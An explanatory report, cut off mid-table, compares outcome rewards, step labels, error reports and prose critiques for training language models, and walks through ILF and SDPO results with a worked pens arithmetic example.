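# Prose feedback on whole answers and structured feedback on intermediate steps in training language models

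## What the two kinds of feedback are

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further for the work they want it to do, and much of that training uses feedback, which is information about an output the model produced. Feedback can be a single bit, right or wrong, or it can be more detailed. A prose critique describes, in free-form writing, what is wrong with a complete answer and often how to fix it. Structured feedback on intermediate steps uses marks from a fixed list to show the step where the model went wrong and sometimes the type of mistake.

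### How feedback reaches a model's weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or program supplies the target text, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that text more probable.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, without needing a target text. A judge or a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An action can be a token, a whole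 reply or, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), one line of a worked solution.

In arithmetic, a program can produce the reward by comparing the final number with an answer key. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a judge would give. Many language models now write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that leads to an answer, so a judge can inspect the reasoning as well as the answer.

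Suppose a model is asked, "Mara buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives away 5. How many are left?" The answer is 19, because 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 19, but the model writes "4 + 6 = 10; 10 - 5 = 5".

An outcome reward, a single score for the final result, is 0 here. Working out which parts of the output caused the failure is called credit assignment, and common methods do little of it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, points out that GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm) gives every token in an answer the same credit. Suppose the model tries the pens problem four times and gets it right once. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. Every token of "4 + 6 = 10; 10 - 5 = 5" gets −0.25, including both the mistaken plus sign and the sensible decision to subtract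 5.

This problem corrects itself over many attempts, since correct solutions also subtract 5 and do not add 4 to 6. But it takes a lot of attempts, and the answers can be long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 tokens per answer on the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Also, if all four attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Richer feedback is attractive largely because of these two weaknesses.

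### Location and form

Two questions classify any piece of feedback. Does it attach to the whole answer or to a step? And is it prose or a choice from a fixed set? The answers are independent of each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats granularity, from whole episodes of behaviour down to single steps, as an attribute of its own, and does not tie natural-language feedback to any one level of it. (The same survey uses "critique" for judgments that are often a plain good or bad, so in this literature the word does not guarantee any prose.)

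Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and researchers have worked on all of them:

| | Choice from a fixed set | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Outcome reward | Prose critique |
| Step | Step label | Prose remark on a step |

The outcome reward for the pens problem belongs in the top left. As an example of prose feedback on whole answers, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model summarise 100 Reddit posts and wrote comments on the summaries in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels. *Dancing with Critiques* (2025) uses prose feedback on individual steps, with a prompt that asks a model to check only the latest reasoning step and, if it is incorrect,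 to explain the error in words.

Error reports fall between labels and prose. The standard example is *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle is the source of the phrase "feedback on intermediate representations". Intermediate representations are whatever a model writes on the way to its answer, such as an equation or an inference rule. Each report must give an error type and may add a position and a hint. A template turns the report into a sentence such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect", where #0 is the first equation. The sentence reads like prose, but without a hint it can only express what is in the list of error types. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) presents a later, related method that checks each step for mathematical errors and for inconsistencies with the question or earlier steps, and uses the result to score the step.

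The location of feedback can also fall between the whole answer and every step. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a kind of supervision that labels every k-th step. With k = 1, almost every step gets a label, and once k reaches the length of the solution, only the outcome does.

### Five pieces of feedback on one wrong answer

Here is what the pens solution would receive under each arrangement.

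| Feedback | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 (wrong) |
| Prose critique | "You added the packs to the pens. Each of the 4 packs holds 6 pens, so multiply first, then take away 5." |
| Step labels | Step 1: incorrect (first error) |
| Error report | Wrong operator, step 1 |
| Prose remark on step 1 | "Adding packs to pens per pack does not give a number of pens." |

The outcome reward shows that 5 is wrong, but not where the error is, why it happened, how to fix it, or that the correct answer is 19. *The Critical Horizon* describes the learner as seeing what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. The reward can also mislead. If the model had written "4 + 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19", it would have received full marks even though the first step is false. Outcome rewards are still attractive because, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),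 they take few resources and scale well wherever an automatic checker exists.

Lightman and colleagues explain what step labels add to a reliable outcome verdict when labelling stops at the first error. If a solution is correct, the labels and the verdict give the same information, that it contains no mistakes. If it is wrong, both show that there is a mistake, and the labels also show where it is.

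The step labels do not explain why a step is wrong, and the reason is easy to miss in the pens solution. "4 + 6 = 10" is true, so the step is wrong only because it is based on a misreading of the problem. The label "incorrect" does not show whether the model should have multiplied, used other numbers or started somewhere else.

The correct label for the second step depends on the labelling convention. Lightman and colleagues would leave "10 - 5 = 5" unlabelled, because it comes after the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, and their label records whether all the steps so far are correct, so they would mark the line incorrect. A judge who looked only at that line would mark it correct, since 10 − 5 is 5. The same line can therefore have different labels in two datasets of "step correctness" even if no annotator made a mistake.

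People can disagree even about which step contains the first error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probability problem in which the annotator marked step 2, although the overcounting that made the answer wrong began in step 1. The paper's evaluation accepts a model's choice of step if it is within one step of the human's.

An error report narrows down the cause of a mistake as well as its location. REFINER's list for math word problems has three types of error (incorrect numbers, incorrect operators and missing operators), so "wrong operator, step 1" rules out the model having taken the wrong figures from the question. Unless the report includes a hint, though, it doesn't give the correct operator, which here is the multiplication sign. There is also no report for a mistake that isn't on the list. If the model had subtracted correctly but then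 answered in packs instead of pens, none of the three types would fit well.

Fixed-set formats limit how much information each piece of feedback can carry, and prose has no such limit. An outcome reward distinguishes two cases, so it carries at most one bit. Labels that stop at the first error distinguish n + 1 cases for a solution of n steps, because the error can be at any step or nowhere. A ten-step solution has 11 cases, or at most about 3.5 bits. Adding one of three error types to the position raises the count to 3n + 1, which is 31 cases for ten steps, or just under 5 bits.

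Prose critiques have room for detail, but not all of them are detailed. The critique in the table gives both cause and remedy, while "Read the question again" contains little more information than the outcome reward. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, argues that scores and rankings cannot capture detailed information about what is wrong with an output. One of its examples of natural-language feedback is "Misses the ethical concerns." No step label could convey this, because the concerns are missing from the whole text.

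Prose feedback is generally harder to train on than the other formats because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number to maximise. Before a critique can change the model's weights, someone has to turn it into a score, a corrected answer for the model to imitate, or some other training target, and this conversion can lose information.

The prose remark on step 1 has a known location and includes an explanation. It doesn't cover the rest of the solution, so this kind of remark would be a poor way to express the complaint about ethical concerns.

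A critique of a whole answer may still point to a particular step, as "you added the packs to the pens" does. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that text feedback can locate an error, name a violated constraint or suggest a fix. This complicates every comparison between the two formats. If a model learns more from critiques than from outcome rewards, the explanation may have helped, or the model may have benefited only from being told where the error was.

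### Near neighbours of the prose critique

Several other kinds of training material resemble prose critiques and are easy to confuse with them.

A demonstration is a complete good answer from a person or a stronger model, here "4 × 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19". It contains everything the model needs for this problem but does not respond to the model's own attempt. Song and colleagues place text feedback between rewards and demonstrations because it gives more information than a single score and takes less effort to produce than a full solution.

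A preference comparison records which of two answers a judge likes better. If the alternative to the model's answer were "4 + 6 = 10; 10 + 5 = 15", a judge would probably prefer the original, which at least subtracts the 5 pens, and the model would learn to favour one wrong answer over another. Scheurer and colleagues turned to written feedback because each comparison conveys so little. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe preference training as the maximal compression of a verbal judgment.

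Explanations of correct labels, such as "The answer is 19 because four packs of six make 24", are prose, and older research on text classifiers often used them. Scheurer and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which gives the reason a known answer is correct, from feedback, which describes how to improve a candidate answer. Writing an explanation requires knowing the right answer, but someone can criticise a dull summary without having a perfect one.

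The last distinction is when the model reads the feedback. If a user replies "you should multiply", the model may well correct itself in that conversation, but its weights don't change, so it may make the same mistake for the next person who asks about boxes of pencils. Tayal and colleagues categorize this use of language at answering time separately from training, whose effects persist. Song and colleagues study the reverse, where the model gets critiques only during training and afterwards has to do well on its first attempt. Some systems use feedback at both times, such as REFINER, whose generator (the model that solves the problems) receives it during training and can receive it again when answering.

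### What "process versus outcome" studies compare

Studies of "process versus outcome" supervision usually compare a label or score on each step ("process") with a label or score on the final answer ("outcome"). Neither kind of feedback is prose, so most of this large literature is not evidence on how prose compares with structured feedback. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the whole field as a move from judging only final answers to scoring individual steps with process reward models.

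In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a typical study, Lightman and colleagues trained some reward models on step labels and others on outcomes, then measured how well each could pick a correct solution from a large batch. They did not train any model on written criticism. They also did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the study does not directly measure how much step labels would improve that model.

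Newer work makes the same comparison by varying the policy's own reward. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model of half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems. One version was rewarded for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and another received 1 or 0 for its final number. The step-based reward led to 63.7% accuracy on the test problems, against 53.8% for the outcome reward. The gap is sizeable, but it comes from one small model. Since both rewards were numbers, the result is evidence only about where feedback is applied.

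The word "process" can cover more than step labels. Uesato and colleagues, who ran the first comprehensive comparison of this kind on a natural-language task, count fine-tuning on human-written solutions as a process-based method. This report classes those solutions as demonstrations, and results from training on them don't show how well training on step labels works.

Tayal and colleagues observe that process supervision keeps annotators' scores but omits the verbal content of their judgments. An annotator may know that Mara's packs call for multiplication, but the training data records only "step 1: incorrect". A typical experiment comparing process and outcome supervision trains one model on that label and another on the 0 for the final answer, so neither model is told that the problem calls for multiplication.

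## Learning from prose critiques by imitating the corrected answer

One way to train on a prose critique is to have a model rewrite the answer to address it. Developers can then fine-tune on the rewritten answer, called a refinement. A group of researchers based mostly at New York University developed this idea as Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and tested it in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts and short Python programs. Their post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* presents ILF as a way to use more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically learns from preference comparisons.

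### The procedure

One round of ILF has five steps. Applied to the pens problem, they would go like this:

1. The model writes an answer: "4 + 6 = 10; 10 - 5 = 5".
2. A person writes a critique: "Each of the 4 packs holds 6 pens, so multiply first, then take away 5."
3. A refiner (a language model, which may or may not be the one in training) reads the problem, the answer and the critique, and writes several refinements. One might be "4 × 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19". Another might multiply correctly and forget the 5 pens.
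4. A selector picks one refinement. For summaries, the selector is a language model that judges whether the new text incorporates the critique. For programs, it is a set of unit tests, which run the code and check its output.
5. Fine-tuning makes the selected refinement more probable as a response to the problem alone.

The training example in step 5 contains neither the first answer nor the critique. The model therefore learns to give the corrected answer at the first attempt, and users don't have to supply critiques later. But the model gets no explanation of what was wrong. A refinement that is correct because the refiner followed the critique has the same effect on the weights as an identical one that is correct by luck. The critique affects training only by changing which refinements the refiner writes and which one the selector picks.

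### Why imitating refinements should work

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, justify the procedure by starting from an ideal distribution over answers. Suppose a reward function R measures the quality of an answer x to a given prompt. The ideal distribution p* gives each answer a probability of

p*(x) ∝ exp(β R(x)).

The constant β sets how strongly p* favours good answers. At β = 0 all answers are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best ones. Training should bring the policy π close to p*, and the derivation measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

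KL(p*, π) = Σ p*(x) log p*(x) − Σ p*(x) log π(x),

where the sums run over all possible answers. Training can't affect the first sum, so minimising the divergence means maximising Σ p*(x) log π(x). That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on answers drawn from p*.

Nobody knows how to draw answers from p* directly. The usual solution is importance sampling, which draws answers from another distribution q and weights each one by p*(x)/q(x) to correct for the difference. In ILF, q is the distribution of refinements that steps 1 to 3 produce. The critique is meant to bring q closer to p* than the distribution of the policy's own first answers is, so that a few samples are enough.

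The weights are still hard to compute, because q(x) is the probability that a model, a human critic and a refiner would together produce exactly this text. Scheurer and colleagues avoid computing q(x) by assuming that it is the same for every refinement. They also replace R(x), the quality of the answer, with a language model's estimate of the probability that the refinement incorporates the critique. Finally, they let β go to infinity.

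Suppose three refinements have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 1, their normalised weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. With β = 10, they are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. As β goes to infinity, the first refinement gets all the weight, and the objective reduces to log π(x) for the best refinement, which is step 5.

The assumption that q is constant looks like the worst of these. Some wordings are far more probable than others. Scheurer and colleagues argue that good human feedback makes all the samples equally good, but that doesn't make them equally probable. The assumption matters little for summaries, because as β grows, exp(β R) outweighs any fixed difference in q, and the same refinement gets the most weight either way. It matters more for programs, because all those that pass the tests have the same reward. Equal weights then favour whichever correct programs the refiner writes most often,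 while p* would spread its probability evenly over all of them.

In practice, the substitute reward is the weakest assumption. A summary can add the fact that the critic said was missing and get another fact wrong. Scheurer and colleagues had people compare the selector's choice with a refinement picked at random, and the selector's choice won 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.0 points. The longest refinement won 65.0% of the time. Their 2022 method, which chose the refinement whose numerical representation was most similar to the critique's, won 48.3% of the time, no better than chance.

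Taking β to infinity is also in tension with one claimed advantage of ILF over reinforcement learning, that it teaches a diverse range of good answers instead of seeking the policy with the highest reward. In the limit, p* covers only the best answers, and the training set has one refinement per post.

### The summarization study

Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques, preferences and demonstrations from the same annotators on the same 5,000 training posts. For each post, the annotators critiqued one machine-written summary, chose the better of two others, and wrote an ideal summary. The critiques averaged about 20 tokens and described only the most important shortcoming, which in 77% of cases was that the summary left out important information.

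The first drafts came from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. FeedME also wrote five refinements for each critique and selected among them. OpenAI did not let outsiders fine-tune FeedME, so the researchers trained the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on the selected refinements. Human evaluators then ranked the trained model's summaries of 698 new posts against human-written ones.

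| Source of the summaries | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| FeedME, the first-draft model | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |

The 22.5% and 31.3% in the table come from two different models, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of ILF. The better baseline is the second row, where GPT-3 learned from drafts that nobody had criticised or revised. ILF scored 4.0 points higher than that. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so if the errors are independent, the gain is less than twice its own standard error.

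ILF's lead over training on human summaries is even smaller, at 2.4 points, and in a second evaluation it was only 0.6 points (36.0% against 35.4%). It is safer to read these results as a tie, although the abstract says that ILF outperforms training on human summaries.

A tie is still surprising, because evaluators preferred the human summaries to the first drafts 83.2% of the time, but the selected refinements only 69.1% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for GPT-3 to imitate. Before fine-tuning, its average loss was 1.37 on refinements and 1.61 on human summaries, and a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. If they are right, part of ILF's benefit comes from having a language model write the target text, regardless of the critique's content.

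ILF also needed a fair amount of data. With only 100 critiques, it reached 19.6%, the same as training on 100 unrevised drafts and slightly below FeedME's 20.8% in that comparison.

The study's best result, 50.8%, came from combining critiques with preferences. The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries. The ILF model then wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. Much of the improvement came from this selection. In the same evaluation, picking from 64 of FeedME's summaries reached 45.1%, while ILF without the reward model reached 36.0%. The combination beat both, so the critiques and the preferences probably provided partly different information, but it requires generating 64 summaries for each one a user sees.

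The researchers ran two further experiments to make more use of the critiques. In one, they trained GPT-3 to write the critique and then the refinement, but its win rate was only 26.1%, compared with 36.0% when it was trained on refinements alone. In the other, they collected new critiques on the fine-tuned model's summaries and trained it again. After three rounds of 100 critiques each, this model did about as well as one trained on 300 refinements from a single round, winning 50.9% of comparisons. When they instead trained GPT-3 from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds together, it won 55.6%. They suspect that a model trained in stages forgets some of what it learned in earlier stages.

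### How much the critiques contributed

Scheurer and colleagues also asked FeedME to improve its drafts without a critique, to check whether the critiques made the refinements better. Evaluators compared each kind of refinement with the first draft. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Kind of refinement | Win rate against the first draft |
|---|---|
| Without a critique | 59.4% |
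| With a critique, chosen at random | 63.9% |
| With a critique, best of five | 69.1% |

Instructing the model to write a better summary, without a critique, accounted for 9.4 points of the improvement from 50% to 63.9%. Adding the critique accounted for the other 4.5, with a standard error of about 2 points on each win rate. The selector, which picked the best of five refinements, added another 5.2 points. Some of this gain may also be due to the critique, since the selector judged refinements by whether they incorporated it. It's hard to say how much, because the comparison didn't test picking the best of five refinements written without a critique.

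The researchers' smaller 2022 study found a bigger effect. Refinements beat the first draft 60.5% of the time with a critique and 50.3% without one. The researchers wrote those critiques themselves, under instructions to say how the summary could be improved, whereas the 2023 annotators could phrase theirs as they liked. The usefulness of the critiques may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different prompts and evaluators.

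In a more direct test, crowd workers judged whether refinements fixed the specific problem that the critic raised. Randomly chosen refinements did so 49.6% of the time when FeedME was given the critique and 30.8% when it wasn't. Selection raised the first figure to 57.4%. So FeedME did use the critiques, though even the selected refinements often failed to fix the problem.

Length may explain some of the improvement in the summaries. FeedME's first drafts averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41. Most critiques were about poor coverage, and among the selection rules that needed no training, choosing the longest refinement worked best. For many of these posts, "write more" might have worked nearly as well as the actual critique.

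The study did not fine-tune a version of GPT-3 on refinements written without critiques, so none of this measures how the critiques affected the trained model.

### The code study

ILF is better suited to programs in one respect, because unit tests can replace the unreliable selector. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginners' programming tasks. Each task has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests, one of which appears in the prompt.

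CodeGen first wrote 30 programs for every task, and on about 321 tasks all 30 failed. The researchers used 172 of these for training, and divided MBPP by task number:

| Task numbers | Tasks used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 11–110 | All 100 | Testing the final model |
| 111–310 | 44 that CodeGen had failed | Training the refiner |
| 311–974 | 128 that CodeGen had failed | Producing refinements to train on |

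For each failed task, an annotator picked a program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few edits as possible. For example, one program was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them. The annotator pointed this out and suggested taking the list in steps of two. The researchers dropped annotations where the repair changed half the program or more. The training data therefore consists of programs that were nearly correct, and the results may not carry over to programs that need a complete rewrite.

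Chen and colleagues trained one copy of CodeGen as the refiner, using the critiques and human repairs for the 44 tasks. They then gave it the critiques for the other 128 tasks, and it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 78 of them (61%). Using one passing program from each of the 78, they trained a fresh copy of CodeGen to write the program from the task description alone.

The main measure is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. If c of n programs for a task are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With 6 correct programs out of 30, for example, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is about 93%. The reported figure is the average over tasks.

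| Training data for CodeGen | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Model-written critiques and refinements (two examples in the prompt) | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points, using only 78 training programs. The abstract of the later journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), reports an improvement from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score after fine-tuning on the reference solutions, which made CodeGen worse at getting a program right first time. With only 100 test tasks, ILF's 3-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence that it works better.

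Chen and colleagues explain the poor result for the reference solutions in much the same way as the tie in the summarization study. CodeGen assigned very low probability to more of the reference programs than of the refinements of its own code, which probably made the reference programs harder to learn from.

The code study is stronger evidence for critiques than the summarization study. CodeGen had failed each training task 30 times out of 30, and a model can't learn from an outcome reward when every attempt fails. With critiques, the refiner found correct programs for most of those tasks. However, the refiner had also trained on 44 human repairs. Some of its 78 successes might not have depended on the critiques, because the study didn't train a refiner to repair programs without them.

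Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of the critique mattered, using CodeGen before any fine-tuning. They gave the model one worked example and either the right critique or one written for a different program. Pass@10 was 13.8% with the right critique and 4.0% with the unrelated one. The model was clearly using the critiques, but an unrelated critique can mislead it, so the gap may overstate how much the right critique helps compared with none.

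### Critiques from a model, and critiques of several bugs

The last row of the results table comes from an attempt to save labour by replacing the human critics with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. With one example in the prompt instead of two, pass@1 was even lower, at 19%. Collecting InstructGPT's feedback on up to 200 tasks improved the results modestly, but they remained below ILF's.

InstructGPT's critiques were often poor. Every program was wrong, but in a sample of 50 critiques, 14% said the program needed no changes and 8% were irrelevant. One read only "Great job!" Human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

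InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the critiques, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. Chen and colleagues note that the refinements were often correct even when the critique was wrong, and only correct ones went into the training set. Bad critiques therefore can't have put incorrect programs into the data, and the lower pass rates may be partly due to a different model writing the code. They expected the gap between human and model critics to narrow as models improved.

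The more bugs a critique mentioned, the less often the refiner's program passed. This is a drawback of putting all the feedback into one piece of prose, because the refiner has to find the place each comment refers to and make all the changes at once. Chen and colleagues propose splitting such critiques up so that the refiner handles one part at a time. They did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which CodeGen models followed instructions better over several turns.

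### Which models can follow a critique

ILF depends on a refiner that follows the critique, and at first this seemed to require a very large model. Scheurer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on the artificial task of removing up to three specified words from a sentence containing up to ten insults while leaving the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the two smaller ones less than 2%. The researchers then used only the largest size.

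The code study showed that training could make up for some of the difference in size. CodeGen, with 6.1 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 2% when repairing programs with one example in its prompt. After fine-tuning on 44 critiques and repairs, it reached 19% on the tasks set aside for producing refinements, though it was trained for only one kind of repair.

By the time of the journal version, general-purpose models could refine code from critiques without special training. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two worked examples and the human critiques, then trained CodeGen on the models' refinements. CodeGen's pass@1 was 34% with GPT-3.5 as the refiner and 32% with GPT-4, close to the 36% with the specially trained refiner. People therefore only have to write the critiques, not the repairs needed to train a refiner. The results also suggest that a more capable refiner does not always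 produce better training data.

One method proposed by Song and colleagues (2026) needs no separate refiner. The policy itself uses the critique to make a second attempt, and training then moves its first attempts towards the second ones. Because the target text comes from the model being trained, it should be close to what that model already writes. Both 2023 studies attribute the success of refinements as training data to this closeness.

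## Turning a critique into a reward or a token-by-token signal

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) trains a model on every token of a corrected answer, including the tokens it already had right. But a critique may concern a single symbol, as "Multiply first, then take away 5" concerns only the plus sign in "4 + 6 = 10; 10 - 5 = 5". Turning the critique into a score doesn't help, because GRPO would apply that score to every token equally. Either way, a critique of the whole answer doesn't determine which tokens should change. In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed ways to use more of the information in a critique.

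### The model as its own teacher

A language model's predictions change when its prompt contains feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use that change as a training signal. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works like this:

1. The policy, here called the student, writes an answer y to a question x.
2. Someone or something returns feedback f, such as a comment or an error message.
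3. The same model gets x and f in its prompt and computes how probable each token of the original answer now is. It doesn't write a new answer. In this role it is called the self-teacher.
4. Training moves the student's predictions towards the self-teacher's at every position in the answer.

The loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. Training holds the self-teacher's side fixed. Otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Each possible next token v then receives its own credit:

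Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

The credit is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable and negative if it makes the token less probable. With made-up probabilities, the first line of the pens solution might look like this:

| Token written | Student's probability | Self-teacher's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
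| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

Almost all the blame falls on the plus sign. The "10" gets very little because it correctly continues "4 + 6 =". SDPO also gives credit to tokens the model didn't write. If the probability of a multiplication sign at the second position rises from 0.30 to 0.90, its credit is +1.10, so the model learns what to write there as well as what to avoid.

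Feedback on a whole answer can produce a training signal for individual tokens. Hübotter and colleagues give a real example from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model wrote a range ending at "n + 1", which includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities changed mainly at the end of the range and hardly at all elsewhere, although nobody had supplied corrected code.

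### How well SDPO works

Hübotter and colleagues used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench for their main coding experiment. The feedback was the output of running the program, such as a runtime error with its line number or a failed test.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful programs | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

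SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The method in the fine-tuning row is close to ILF, with the model refining its own programs. SDPO scored 6 points higher than this method, which suggests that correcting the model's own attempts works better than imitating repaired ones, at least on this task.

To separate the value of the feedback from that of token-level credit, the researchers averaged SDPO's credits over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same amount. This version still beat GRPO, but the full version did better, so both the feedback and the token-level credit helped.

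Besides program output, SDPO could put a successful solution in the self-teacher's prompt if one of the model's other attempts at the problem had produced one. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

Experiments on science questions and tool use used only these successful solutions, with no written feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, with large differences between subjects. In chemistry, the open model Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO scored higher with both models tested. These results support the training method but aren't evidence about critiques.

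Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails. The researchers picked nine coding problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained it on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without training.

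The coding results call for some caution because they all come from Qwen models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of self-distillation, points out that even random training signals can raise Qwen models' scores on reasoning tests. The gains with Olmo make this a less likely explanation for SDPO's gains as a whole.

### Does the token signal find the error?

The "Don't include n" example is only one case. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on hundreds of wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the sentences that contained errors, and two others had to agree. They then measured how much more the self-teacher's predictions changed just after the first error than after correct sentences in the same solution. They expressed this difference in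 standard deviations. A score of 0 means the signal doesn't distinguish the error from correct sentences.

| Added to the self-teacher's prompt | Score on three sets of problems |
|---|---|
| A correct reference solution | −0.17, +0.14, +0.07 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, +0.99, +0.78 |
| A critique by the student itself | +0.16, +0.25, +0.18 |

The student here was Qwen3-1.7B. The self-teacher barely reacted to the errors when its prompt contained a correct solution, but it reacted clearly when the prompt contained a critique by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 had based its critiques on the same reference solutions, so the self-teacher had access to the relevant information in both cases. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error means comparing two solutions, and that a critic has to work through this comparison to write down what is wrong, while a model that only scores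 tokens never does.

Their critiques quoted each faulty sentence and explained the fault. Locating the error depended mostly on the quotation, while the drop in the faulty tokens' probability came mostly from the explanation.

This is good evidence that critiques suit token-level training better than demonstrations do. It also suggests that SDPO's accuracy gains in science, though real, may not come from finding errors, since the self-teacher saw a successful solution and no critique.

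Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, give another reason for doubt. When they gave self-teachers worked solutions and asked whether partial answers were correct so far, the self-teachers recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones. In a training experiment, students whose teachers had no worked solution did at least as well as students whose teachers had one, and 15 points better for a model with 4 billion parameters. The teachers used Qwen's long-reasoning mode and the students did not, and the students evidently learned from this difference. SDPO has no such difference, since its student and self-teacher are nearly identical without feedback. But when a teacher has any advantage besides the feedback, measuring what the feedback contributed requires a matched run without it.

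### When a better teacher makes the policy worse

Moving the student towards the self-teacher can lower the student's reward, even if the feedback improves the self-teacher's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves this for losses of SDPO's type, using a counterexample with three possible answers: excellent, mediocre and bad. The table uses made-up probabilities and one idealised training step of each kind.

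| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after an SDPO-type step | Student after a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average reward | | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

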